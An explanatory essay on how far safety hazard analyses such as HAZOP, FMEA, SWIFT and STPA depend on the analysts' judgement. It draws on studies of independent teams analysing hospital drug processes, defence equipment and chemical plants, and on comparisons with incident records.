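# How reliable is human judgement in brainstorming-based safety analysis?

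## How a brainstorming-based safety analysis works and where judgement enters

A safety analysis is an organised search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before the harm happens. Engineers analyse chemical plants, aircraft, railways and cars this way, and hospitals analyse processes such as prescribing drugs. Industry standards often require it. Searching early helps because a design is cheap to change while it is still on paper, and people can't plan safeguards against dangers they haven't thought of.

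The analysts look for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to harm if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear power plant. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material, a city lies nearby and the wind blows towards it. The engineers can control the release, but not the wind and perhaps not the city, so the release is the hazard.

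Most of the search for hazards happens in meetings. A review from 2000 counted 38 named techniques for identifying risks, and Turner (2018), in *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, judges that about 30% of them are variants of one kind of workshop. In these workshops, a facilitator leads a team from several disciplines through the system piece by piece, the team says what could go wrong with each piece, and a scribe usually fills in a worksheet. Turner describes one for an offshore oil and gas development that lasted eight days. Twelve people attended throughout, another 15 came for parts of it, and they worked through 71 drawings, averaging 49 minutes each.

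### Four common methods

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, goes back to work at the chemical company ICI in 1963. The team picks one point in the plant, such as a pipe or a pump, states how it should behave, and combines a short list of guide words with physical quantities to identify possible deviations. For example, "no" and "flow" give no flow, and "more" and "temperature" give overheating. For each deviation, the team suggests causes, works out consequences, checks the existing safeguards and recommends action if these seem too weak. *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, lists nine possible causes for "no flow" alone, including a blockage, a burst pipe and a wrongly fitted return valve.

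In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, analysts take each part or step in turn, list the ways it can fail and follow each failure to its effects. Hospitals use a version called HFMEA. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran one on a London service for patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin. In a six-hour session that included lunch, three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer went through a diagram of the service's tasks and scored every failure they could think of from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for severity. A chart converted the two scores into a colour, and only amber and red failures qualified for closer study.

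On the same day, five other staff members analysed the same service using the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a quicker workshop built on questions, and finished in two hours. The first task in the diagram was to obtain the list of patients for a clinic, so the facilitators asked what would happen if nobody obtained it, and then what would follow from that.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, so it also covers accidents in which every component works as its designer intended. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them; draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback; ask how each control action could become unsafe; and write scenarios that explain why that might happen. For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas,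 2013) lists four possibilities: a necessary command is missing, an unsafe one is given, a command comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or goes on too long.

### A water heater, worked through

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, designed a water heater on paper to test whether ChatGPT could help with STPA. In the simplest version, which is small enough to analyse by hand, a controller sends an "enable" signal to a heater, which warms the water in a tank for as long as the signal lasts. A thermometer reports the water temperature to the controller, which tries to hold it at a set value. Water enters at between 5 and 60 degrees Celsius and flows out at the same rate, and the surrounding air stays above zero. The hazard is that the water leaving the tank is hotter than 90 degrees.

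The 90-degree limit was a judgement. Water scalds skin well below that, so an analyst with a shower in mind would have set it lower. Treating this as the only hazard was also a judgement, which Diemert and Weber made openly by ending the description with a sentence that ruled out any further dangerous events. In trial runs without that sentence, ChatGPT suggested others, such as the tank freezing. Freezing is unlikely at the stated temperatures, but the sentence also excludes every other hazard from water that is too cold. For example, lukewarm tanks can breed Legionella, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease. An analyst who considers only the stated hazard will miss this one, however carefully they apply the prompts.

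The first prompt is "not provided", meaning the controller never sends the signal. The outflow would not then exceed 90 degrees, because the heater is off and the water came in at 60 degrees at most. A careful analyst might still *notice* that the description sets a lower limit for the air temperature but no upper one, and would then have to *decide* that nobody will install the tank somewhere hotter than 90 degrees. That decision is easy here, but on a real plant such assumptions can be harder to spot and settle.

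"Too late" means the signal comes after the water has cooled. Most people will answer no again, since late heating means cold water. To answer yes, the analyst has to imagine a controller that adds up the temperature error over time. If the heater starts late, the accumulated error can keep it running well past the set value. Diemert and Weber do not specify how their controller works, so the analyst must notice the gap and then decide whether to ask the designer or assume something.

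"Applied too long" is clearly hazardous, because the controller leaves the signal on after the water has reached the set value and the temperature climbs past 90. The analyst then has to explain why a controller would do that, but the guidance offers only broad headings such as incorrect feedback, design errors and component failures. The analyst has to imagine the specific causes. The thermometer might stick at a low reading, somebody might enter a set value of 95, or the heater's switch might weld shut, so that the heater keeps running even though the controller has correctly ended the signal.

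Some problems are less obvious. In Diemert and Weber's example, the thermometer measures the water inside the tank, but the controller receives the reading as the temperature of the water flowing out. Because hot water rises, the two temperatures can differ if the outlet is at the top and the thermometer is near the bottom, and the controller may keep heating when the outflow is already too hot. No prompt leads directly to this problem, so whether a reader notices it depends on knowing how tanks behave and reading closely at that moment.

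Diemert and Weber needed six questions for this version, one for each of their six prompts. Two larger versions, with valves and a second feedback loop, took 28 and 44 questions. Even the largest is tiny compared with 71 drawings of an offshore platform.

In *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, Turner (2019) applied the same treatment to the workshop itself, splitting it into 25 steps and asking how people could get each one wrong. Several of the errors match the water heater example: the team cannot think of a credible hazard, misses a cause and so dismisses a real hazard, loses focus, or identifies a deviation that nobody writes down. Turner did this at a desk and attached no probabilities, so the list shows where errors could occur but not how often. However, a team repeats the central steps hundreds or even thousands of times in one study, so even a small chance of error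 each time could plausibly have a large effect.

### Why the prompts do not settle the answers

In his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas compared parallel analyses of the same systems and blamed some of the omissions on the way the methods direct the search. He wrote that the procedures of HAZOP and a second method, work safety analysis, "resemble a heuristic rather than an algorithmic procedure". A heuristic is a rule of thumb for looking in promising places. Unlike an algorithm, it doesn't fix every step, so two people who follow it from the same starting point can reach different results.

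Drawing the diagram and answering the questions take judgement, but listing the questions is nearly mechanical. Once the analysts have drawn the diagram and chosen the hazards, they combine every control action with every prompt and every hazard. Anyone could generate this list and check that the team left no combination out.

Two official descriptions of HAZOP disagree about what the guide words achieve. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence says they "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems". The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), claims less. It describes the study as a creative process that uses deviations as "triggering devices" for the team's imagination and relies on specialists with "intuition and good judgement", and it acknowledges that the choice of properties to examine is partly subjective. The Ministry's claim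 is true, at most, of the questions the team asks, because a team can ask about "no flow" in every pipe in the plant and still miss an important cause.

Diemert and Weber list several attempts to automate parts of hazard analysis with formal models, in which a program searches a precise description of a system for dangerous combinations. All of these still depend on human judgement, because a skilled analyst must first build the model. The program searches the model thoroughly, but if the analyst never thought of water forming layers in a tank, the model will not include them and the program cannot find the hazards they cause.

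### Scoring an analysis without an answer key

If two teams can follow the same method and produce different lists, it helps to have a way of saying how different, and how good, the lists are. Suokas proposed three measures, which Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, write out as formulas. In words:

- Reliability = hazards that one analyst or team found ÷ hazards that everyone in the experiment found between them
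- Coverage = hazards that the method found ÷ hazards from the whole experiment that fall within that method's search pattern
- Validity = hazards in accident reports that the method also found ÷ all hazards in those accident reports

Suppose two teams each run a HAZOP on the same plant. Team A lists 12 hazards and team B lists 10, with 6 on both lists, which makes 16 different hazards. Team A's reliability is 12/16, or 75%, and team B's is 10/16, or 62.5%. A third group then does an FMEA and finds seven new hazards, four of which a HAZOP should catch, bringing the total within HAZOP's scope to 20. Team A's analysis covers 12/20 of these, or 60%. Finally, someone extracts eight hazards from accident reports on similar plants. Five are on team A's list, so the validity of team A's analysis is 5/8, or 62.5%.

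The reliability figure depends on how many teams take part, because each new team can only enlarge the denominator. If a third HAZOP team had added four hazards, team A would have dropped from 75% to 60% with the same list. Reliability percentages from experiments of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. The figure can also be high when teams miss most of the hazards. Two teams that find the same five hazards and overlook the same fifty both score 100%. Nor does the figure show how much two lists overlap. Teams A and B have only 6 of 16 hazards in common, or 37.5%.

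Counting hazards also takes judgement, because someone has to decide which entries are the same. In the military procurement project that Caseley and colleagues studied, one contractor wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". Caseley and colleagues treated these as a match, but noted that the second could also mean noise that reveals a position to an enemy. In another case, one contractor listed "Human error" where the other listed three more specific entries, including inadequate training. The denominator of every formula above depends on whether these count as one hazard or three.

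The lists cannot be marked against a complete list of the system's hazards, because no such list exists. Accidents reveal some hazards, but Caseley and colleagues note that they may not have revealed them all even by the time a system goes out of service. A hazard need not cause an accident. For example, a chemical plant can release poison on a day when the wind carries it out to sea, or can have a fault that would release poison but never meets the conditions that set it off. Potts and colleagues add that risk analysis is itself subjective, so there is no criterion to judge it by. The water heater is an example, since its number of hazards depends on whether the analyst cares about scalding at 60 degrees or at 90, and whether cold water counts. The system's boundary also depends on the analyst, and Leveson and Thomas call it an abstraction that the analyst conceives.

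Another test, which doesn't use the lists, is whether safety improves after an analysis. Potts and colleagues considered this but thought it would be hard to separate the effect of the analysis from everything else that changes. They compared methods with one another instead, as most of the measures above do. These comparisons can reveal a hazard that one team misses and another finds, but not one that every team misses. If a study reports 90% coverage, the analysis found 90% of the hazards that some group of people thought of, and the true share can only be the same or lower.

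### The claim about experience, attentiveness and creativity

Diemert and Weber conclude in their introduction that, because hazard analysis involves brainstorming and relies on analysts' judgement and creativity, its outcomes are sensitive to an analyst's experience, attentiveness, creativity, and knowledge of the system's technical principles and operating environment. They use this claim to motivate a second source of ideas, and their experiment tested ChatGPT in that role. The experiment did not compare experienced analysts with novices, or alert analysts with tired ones, and they cite no study that did.

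The water heater example makes the claim easy to believe. An engineer who has replaced a welded switch will think of welded switches. Noticing the mismatch over the thermometer takes attention, perhaps more so at question 44 than at question 1. Seeing that the controller could overshoot after a late start takes technical knowledge, and suspecting this with no hint in the description takes some inventiveness.

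But these stories concern one toy example, and the claim could be wrong in more than one way. A novice who follows the prompts patiently might find nearly what an expert finds. A factor might also have the opposite of its expected effect. Caseley and colleagues mention that in one of Suokas's cases the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. Much of the difference between lists may also have little to do with who the analysts are. Anyone who brainstorms twice about the same system will probably produce two somewhat different lists, because different things come to mind on different days. A second session with the same people would recover much of what the first one missed if the differences are mostly chance, but very little if they come from knowledge that the team lacks. In that case, the team would need someone who has that knowledge.

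The safety profession relies heavily on these meetings, but researchers have repeatedly found little evaluation of its methods. Suokas wrote in 1985 that empirical evaluations were uncommon, and *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis in the chemical industry* (1988) repeated that critics and defenders alike had little scientific evaluation to draw on. In *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation*, Rae, Nicholson and Alexander (2010) classified two years of papers from a British system safety conference. They found a small group of observational studies with strong evaluation and a large group of papers offering unevaluated guidance. Most of the guidance papers did not contain enough information for others to evaluate them. In 2014 Potts and colleagues still found little evidence on the reliability or validity of the methods they were about to use.

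These analyses are hard to study partly because their records are hard to obtain. Turner describes workshop records as essentially the minutes of a meeting, mostly in prose and often highly confidential. In *Risk Assessment in the Wild*, Rae and Hawkins wanted to study risk assessments as people actually write them, rather than the standards and forms that tell people how to. They collected genuine documents from several industries through public searches, freedom of information requests and private requests. Because the selection was arbitrary, they could not use the documents to test hypotheses about how common any strength or weakness is.

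## Separate teams analysing the same system

The most direct way to find out how much an analysis depends on the analysts is to have two teams analyse the same system independently and compare their lists. Organisations seldom have a reason to pay for the same work twice, and Caseley and colleagues name the need for two independent teams as the main drawback of this method. The comparisons below come from hospitals, a defence contract, chemical plants and a hydropower station. The overlap between teams ranged from about a seventh of the hazards to complete agreement. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers counted as a hazard and how strictly they compared the wording.

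### Two hospital teams, two antibiotics

The experiment that kept the most the same between teams, apart from their members, took place in a London hospital trust. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, recruited 14 staff to analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics given into a vein. Too high a dose can damage the kidneys or hearing, so staff take blood samples and adjust the dose accordingly. Shebl divided the volunteers into two teams of seven by when they could attend, making sure each had a senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist. None had taken part in an FMEA before.

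Each team met four times for 90 minutes. The same two facilitators ran both sets of meetings and gave both teams the same first step, the decision to start the drug, and the same last step, the decision to stop or continue it. Each team diagrammed the steps in between, and the diagrams were similar. The teams then listed what could go wrong.

Each team listed 50 failures, and 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl reports the overlap as 17% of a combined total of 100, but that total counts each shared failure twice. The teams found 83 different failures, so they had about 20% in common. Each team scores 60% on the reliability formula (50 ÷ 83), but that score makes the result look much better than it is.

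The teams also listed 21 and 32 causes, 10 of which were the same. Most of these shared causes, such as lack of knowledge, lack of time and poor communication, would fit almost any workplace. The teams recommended 26 and 39 remedies, nine of which were the same.

Some of the differences match the members' jobs. Team one included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. Team two had four pharmacists and put a pharmacy review into its diagram twice. It also included more than one check for MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, while team one never mentioned MRSA. The ground rules probably encouraged these differences, because members were to list failures they met in their daily practice, which differs between pharmacists and nurses.

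### Deciding whether two entries are the same hazard

In the defence project, Caseley and colleagues sorted the comparisons between the two contractors' entries into four classes:

- Class 1: the wording and meaning are equivalent, as with "Inadvertent xxx operation" and "XXX inadvertently activated" (the real function is secret).
- Class 2: the wording differs and the match takes some judgement, but the intent is clearly the same. They put the two entries about noise here.
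- Class 3: one entry corresponds to several, or several to several, as with the entries about human error.
- Class 4: the entry has no counterpart. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

An experienced reader needed very little time for classes 1 and 2, and class 3 caused the most trouble. Class 4 contains the possible omissions, but an entry can also be there because the reader was strict.

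Potts and colleagues measured how much the reader matters. Two of the researchers had sat through both workshops on the warfarin service, so they had heard what the participants meant. Working separately, they judged whether each risk on one list had a match on the other, and their agreement came to a kappa of 0.48. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

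A kappa of 0 means that two people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose, for example, that each researcher called 40% of the risks matched. If they did this at random, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%, of the risks. A kappa of 0.48 would then mean that they agreed on about 75% of the risks and disagreed on about 33 of the 133.

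Both researchers said that partial matches caused the difficulty, so they added a category for them and discussed the remaining cases until they agreed. One workshop had written "Unaware of patient transport needs" and the other had a broader entry about failing to identify patients' special requirements. The researchers called this a partial match because transport is one such requirement. The two counts were uneven because an entry from one workshop sometimes matched several from the other. The SWIFT group had one entry for a patient who is unaware of an invitation, while the HFMEA group had two, one for invitations from the hospital and one for those from the community clinic.

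Shebl had the same difficulty and matched failures generously. One of the 17 shared failures pairs a doctor not checking the available laboratory results before starting treatment with a failure to send a sample to the laboratory at all. These failures are different and need different remedies. Another pairs not finding a doctor to write the prescription with doctors, especially junior or temporary ones, failing to write it. A stricter reader who rejected both pairs would count 15 shared failures out of 85, or 18% instead of 20%. In this study, at least, disagreement over individual pairs doesn't change the conclusion.

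### How much two lists have in common

The two warfarin workshops identified largely different risks, even after the researchers had resolved their disagreements about which ones matched. Of the SWIFT group's 61 risks, 17 fully matched a risk on the HFMEA list, 11 partly matched and 33 had no match. Of the HFMEA group's 72 risks, 16 fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, 14 partly matched and 42 had no match. Potts and colleagues had given both groups the same diagram, the same facilitators and a similar mix of occupations. The facilitators ran the SWIFT session first, so anything they carried over into the HFMEA session would have made the lists more alike.

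The two defence contractors' hazard logs eventually matched much more closely. The contractors were competing to supply equipment for a vehicle, and worked from the same statement of user needs under the same safety standard. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and they recorded 344 and 350 hours on early safety tasks. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard logs halfway through this stage of the project and found 22 hazards in common out of 64. At the end of the stage, a different auditor, who had not seen the earlier result, found 35 in common out of 46.

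The table expresses all these figures as the number of shared hazards divided by the number of distinct hazards on the two lists combined. Every row compares two teams, so extra teams can't enlarge the denominator.

| Comparison | Hazards on each list | Shared | Shared ÷ all different hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and colleagues, full matches only | 61 and 72 | 17 and 16 | about 14% |
| Potts and colleagues, with partial matches | 61 and 72 | 28 and 30 | about 28% |
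| Shebl | 50 and 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Caseley and colleagues, mid-point | 46 and 40 | 22 | 34% |
| Caseley and colleagues, mid-point, without optional features | 45 and 33 | 22 | 39% |
| Caseley and colleagues, end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 76% |

The optional features were enhancements that the customer proposed and later dropped, so 39% is the fairer figure to compare with the 76%. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects hazard identification maturing as the designs settled, which is plausible. But the number of matches rose by 13 while one log shrank by five entries and the other grew by only eight, so the contractors must have deleted, replaced or reworded many entries. The change of auditor may also have contributed. Potts's two researchers often disagreed even though they had watched the same workshops, so a more lenient second auditor could account for several extra matches.

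Two less detailed comparisons also found differences between separate teams. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, looked at two industrial processes, each running at several sites where a separate team had done the HAZOP. A hazard was as likely to be listed by only one site as by all of them. Agreement among all sites is a strict test, since a single team's omission prevents it. An advantage of this comparison is that the teams were doing their ordinary work, not taking part in an experiment. Backlund and Hannu (2002), in *Can we make maintenance decisions on risk analysis results?*, compared three independent analyses of one hydropower plant in Sweden, where power companies wanted to use risk analysis to decide which maintenance to do first. They found major differences in how the analysts worked and what they concluded, and they urge companies to specify carefully what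 they want before commissioning an analysis.

### Reasons for a difference other than an omission

Sometimes a hazard is on only one team's list because the other team's system doesn't have it. The two defence contractors were designing different equipment to meet the same need, and one design used more toxic materials than the other. Schmidt and Herbig make a similar concession about their title, since supposedly identical plants rarely are identical. Their sites may differ in layout, staffing or weather, so a HAZOP team may correctly list a hazard that exists only at its own site.

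Differences in procedure can also produce different lists from equally good discussions. After new British safety regulations for offshore installations in 1992, the regulator wanted to know whether the HAZOPs it was receiving were any good. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten operating companies for it and found that a large majority had altered the standard industry guide in ways of their own. The companies differed in several respects that bear directly on a comparison of lists:

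- Some recorded only the items that called for action. Others also recorded hazards that the design already guarded against, and others made an entry for every guide word even when the team had found nothing.
- Most gave their teams an in-house checklist of prompts for each guide word, a few used a published one, and a few used none.
- Some set or advised a maximum length for a session, some left it to the leader's discretion, and some did not control the time at all.
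- Start-up, shut-down and maintenance are often more dangerous than normal running. Some companies examined them separately, while others folded them into the study of normal operation.

The recording rule matters most when comparing teams. Two teams might discuss the same pipe and agree that a relief valve deals with the overpressure, but one company's rules would put the overpressure on the list and another's would leave it out. Anyone comparing the two documents later would wrongly conclude that one team had missed it. Rushton and colleagues chose the ten companies for variety, so their survey can't show how common each practice is. They also did not test whether any of the practices changed the hazards that teams found.

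*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982), from an older Danish project, describes two HAZOPs of similar chemical equipment at one company. For the later one, the analysts added a checklist to the forms, listing the most common causes of trouble from the earlier worksheets. On the equipment common to both plants, the team recorded nine potential disturbances without the checklist and 19 with it. Taylor and colleagues credit the checklist, and it probably helped. But the analysts had already studied similar equipment once, and they spent roughly twice as long in meetings on each vessel or section of pipe, so the checklist's effect can't be separated from those of practice and extra time.

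Workshop length may also explain some of the difference in the warfarin study, since the HFMEA session was three times as long as the SWIFT session. Nine of the ten participants complained of too little time. The SWIFT group listed 16 risks for the first task in the diagram and only five for the last, while the HFMEA group listed eight and 12, which suggests that the SWIFT group ran out of time. However, time can't be the whole explanation, because the shorter list would then be roughly a subset of the longer one. More than half of the SWIFT group's risks, including 12 for the first task alone, had no counterpart among the HFMEA group's 72. Something about the people, the prompts or the course of the conversation also led the groups to identify different risks.

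Shebl's experiment rules out most of these explanations. Both teams used the same method for the same number of hours, with the same facilitators and hospital policies, yet they had only a fifth of the failures in common. The remaining explanations are team composition and chance, which the design cannot separate. Separating them would require running the same team twice on an unchanged process and comparing the two lists. Shebl mentions earlier hospital studies that repeated an FMEA with the same people, but they had changed the process in between, so a new list could reflect the new process.

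### Main events and fine detail

Separate teams tend to agree more on the main hazards than on how they arise. Suokas compared his parallel analyses at three levels: hazards, deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and determining factors (standing weaknesses in the system). According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP's reliability for hazards reached 100% (complete agreement) in one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when deviations and determining factors were included.

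Fifty per cent is a very low score on this measure, because two analysts with equally long lists and nothing in common would each score 50%. The figure may come from an analyst whose list was short, so it doesn't prove that the lists were completely different. Still, people who agree perfectly on hazards can evidently disagree on causes. Safeguards usually act on causes, so knowing that a vessel may overheat is of limited use to an engineer who hasn't considered that a stuck thermometer could cause it.

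The European Union's ASSURANCE project (1998–2001) found something similar on a larger scale. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* how seven teams analysed one ammonia storage plant. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator. They visited the site together, received the same documents and settled open questions by email so that everybody had the same information. Each team then used its own method to look for hazards. Some started from an accident and worked back to combinations of faults that could cause it. Others started from individual deviations and worked forward to their consequences, using methods such as HAZOP and SWIFT. Still others split the plant into areas and went through checklists of possible releases.

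The teams studied accident scenarios that differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important events. This is the most encouraging result in this group of studies, and it involves experienced professionals. However, the case was favourable. The plant stores one dangerous substance in large tanks, which it fills and empties through pipes and loading arms. An analyst who knows ammonia and sees a 15,000-tonne tank on the drawing will ask what happens if it leaks, whatever the method. Unlike analysts in ordinary practice, the teams could also draw on each other's questions.

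The warfarin study is less reassuring about whether teams agree on the most serious risks. None of the HFMEA group's 12 top-rated risks had a full match on the SWIFT list. Five had a partial match and seven had none, including recording an incorrect dose and failing to make sure that the patient understands a new one. Potts and colleagues also report that the HFMEA group wanted to study 42 risks further. The SWIFT group fully matched eight of these (19%) and eight of the other 30 (27%). The numbers are too small to show that teams agree less on serious risks, but they give no sign that teams agree more on them.

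A clinic may be harder to analyse than a tank farm. Its dangers lie in messages, records and conversations, which don't appear on a drawing as large objects, and people can describe the same lapse in many ways. ASSURANCE was also a three-year project for specialists, while the warfarin groups had an afternoon or less to use a method that was new to them.

### Agreeing on a hazard, disagreeing about its importance

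Finding the same hazard does little good if one team ranks it at the top and the other near the bottom, since organisations usually act on the top of the list. In Shebl's study, each team scored every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The two teams gave different numbers to all 17 failures they had both identified. Identifying the wrong patient scored 12 in one team and 168 in the other. Giving a dose at the wrong time scored 100 in team one and 576 in team two, which was team two's highest score.

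Team two generally gave higher scores, and multiplying the scores enlarged the difference. A team that scores each scale 60% higher ends up with products about four times as large, which is roughly the ratio between the two teams' totals for the shared failures. Uniformly higher scoring would have left the order of priorities unchanged, but the teams' top fives had no failure in common. Team one's top five contained failures in prescribing and monitoring, such as not checking the patient's kidney function, while team two's contained mostly failures in giving the drug. If the hospital had acted on every failure scoring 168 or more, team one's analysis would have led to three actions and team two's to 34.

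In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021), staff from two American cancer centres drew up a single list of 87 ways in which a whole-body radiation treatment could go wrong, then scored it separately. Using one list avoided the difficulty of comparing lists written in different words. Only six failures appeared in both centres' top 20. Some of this difference is reasonable, because one centre measured the dose on the patient's body at every treatment and the other had stopped doing so, so a dose error would be easier to detect at the first. But scores also differed widely between professions at the same centre. At one, the physicists' scores averaged 81.6 and those of the therapists who deliver the treatment averaged 9.6.

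The defence contractors, who rated only severity, came closer to agreement. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared at the end. Seven differed by one grade, three by two grades and two by three grades. In those last two cases, one contractor called the hazard negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Caseley and colleagues looked into the large discrepancies and found that the designs reasonably explained most of them, for example through the use of more toxic materials.

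In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) draw on evidence from hospitals to advise against using FMEA scores to set priorities. They would keep the stage in which staff from different disciplines map the process together. This fits the antibiotic experiment, where the maps were the part of the two teams' analyses that agreed.

The ammonia teams disagreed most when they estimated how often accidents would happen. Each team made estimates for the same 11 accidents. The closest estimates, for a broken four-inch pipe, differed by a factor of 12. For a break between a road tanker and its unloading arm, the estimates ranged from about once in 270 years to once in nearly seven million. Lauridsen and colleagues traced some of the spread to differences in how the teams interpreted the same plant. For a major leak from the pipeline that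 feeds the plant, one team assumed that the relevant stretch was 10 metres long and another assumed 1,000.

Six of the seven teams used probabilities, and despite these gaps they largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. All six ranked a road tanker bursting as the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent faults each accident would need, and by that measure a tanker bursting was among the most likely.

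A team's stated uncertainty may not indicate how far another team's estimate would differ. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise in which several teams estimated the reliability of the same system. Each team's margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

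## Safety analyses compared with recorded incidents

Incident records can sometimes reveal a hazard that every team missed, which comparing the teams cannot do. A researcher collects reports of accidents and near misses and checks whether the analysis named their causes. The proportion it named is its validity. Some researchers check the reports against a list that a real team wrote, while others judge whether a team using a certain method would have found the causes. Occasionally, analysts study a system without knowing that it has already had an accident.

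A team can miss a hazard that another team finds (an individual blind spot) or one that every team in the comparison misses (a shared omission). Adding a second team should find many of the hazards in the first team's blind spots, but it won't do much about shared omissions if both teams think alike and work from the same documents.

### Incidents at Finnish process plants

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a databank. They treated each description as evidence of what had contributed to the event, and then decided which contributors a plant-wide analysis would have identified. They did this for HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis, and the management oversight and risk tree (MORT). Action error analysis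 looks for possible mistakes in the operators' tasks. MORT is a large ready-made chart of questions about how an organisation manages its risks.

The overall validity was 0.55, so the methods would have identified a little over half of the contributors. Validity was lower for causes further from the equipment. The examples in the table apply Suokas and Pyy's three categories to the water heater.

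| Where the contributor lies | Validity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 | The thermometer sticks at a low reading |
| People | 0.49 | A technician skips the thermometer's calibration |
| Management and information | 0.33 | Nobody has put calibration on the maintenance schedule |

The last score is low even though MORT is designed to find management causes. Suokas and Pyy judged that the hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' mistaken beliefs about what was happening inside the process. Design errors are particularly hard to find with HAZOP because the team looks for deviations from how the plant should behave, and a plant can follow a bad design without deviating.

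An incident usually has several contributors, so 0.55 doesn't mean that 45% of the accidents would have been unforeseen. A team that thought only of the stuck thermometer could prevent the scald by fitting a second thermometer, even if it never learned that nobody had scheduled the calibration.

The main weakness of the study is that Suokas and Pyy judged what a team would have found instead of having a team do the analyses. They already knew what had happened, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. The prompt "more temperature" would certainly lead a team to consider overheating, but it is much less certain to lead them to the particular fault that caused it. Suokas and Pyy also expected the methods to cover management factors mostly in general terms, not in the specific form they took in the incident. An entry such as "poor supervision" applies to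 so many accidents that it does little to prevent any particular one. For both reasons the scores are probably too high, although a real team might also remember near misses at its own plant that no method would have prompted it to consider.

Suokas also measured HAZOP on its own, and Caseley and colleagues give his results as 89% for coverage and 71% for validity. The figures differ partly because validity counts hazards that HAZOP isn't designed to look for, and coverage doesn't. Some of the missing 29% may therefore be outside the method's scope, and some may be hazards that a HAZOP should catch but that nobody in the experiment thought of. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell how many were of each kind. The first kind calls for another method, and the second for different people or better prompts.

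### The missing dose

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the failures listed by two hospital teams, which had analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of the 52 reports about these drugs, 22 met the study's criteria, and 13 of those (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two concerned prescriptions for the wrong route of administration and seven concerned missed doses.

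Neither team listed omitted doses, the most common failure in the reports, even though the members worked in those hospitals. Both teams did list doses given at the wrong time.

FMEA has no fixed words for the ways a step can fail. HAZOP's "no" or STPA's "not provided" would have made somebody ask what happens if the nurse doesn't give the dose. A mechanical prompt could plausibly prevent this sort of shared omission, although Shebl and colleagues did not test one.

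The 59% score would have been 91% (20 out of 22) if a lenient reader had counted a missed dose as an extremely late one. With only 22 incidents, chance alone could put the score anywhere from roughly 39% to 77%. The score also counts incidents, whereas Suokas's formula counts hazards, so one missing entry counted as seven misses. On the other hand, 59% is the score for both teams' lists combined, and either team alone would have scored the same or lower.

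Shebl and colleagues also sent the analysis to 56 staff who had been invited to the meetings but hadn't taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age. Comparing the two teams' analyses with each other would not have revealed these omissions, because both teams had made them.

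Of the 22 incidents, the teams failed to anticipate nine, all of which involved missed doses or wrong routes. The hospital would therefore not have noticed the gap over allergies if it had checked the analysis only against its incident reports.

### How a diagram limited two workshops

The two workshops on the London warfarin service had largely different lists, but they also had gaps in common. Potts and colleagues could see these because the service had a history of other safety work, including investigations of critical incidents, interviews with staff and the minutes of a board that oversaw clinical quality. Some of the main concerns in that work hardly appeared in either workshop:

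- Communication with other health services, especially general practitioners, was a key problem in the earlier investigations.
- The board had spent a lot of time on the choice of machine for measuring how fast blood clots, and on how to check its accuracy.
- The board had also discussed whether the rooms were suitable for a clinic.
- Neither group mentioned that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record that patients carry.

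Potts and colleagues trace much of this to the diagram of tasks that both groups worked through. It covered only what the service directly controlled, so the discussion left out failures such as a general practitioner never sending a letter. The investigations and interviews strongly indicated that the most serious risks arise outside the service's direct control, when patients pass from one organisation to another. Using one diagram made the experiment fairer, but it also gave both groups the same gap, which a third group using it would probably have shared.

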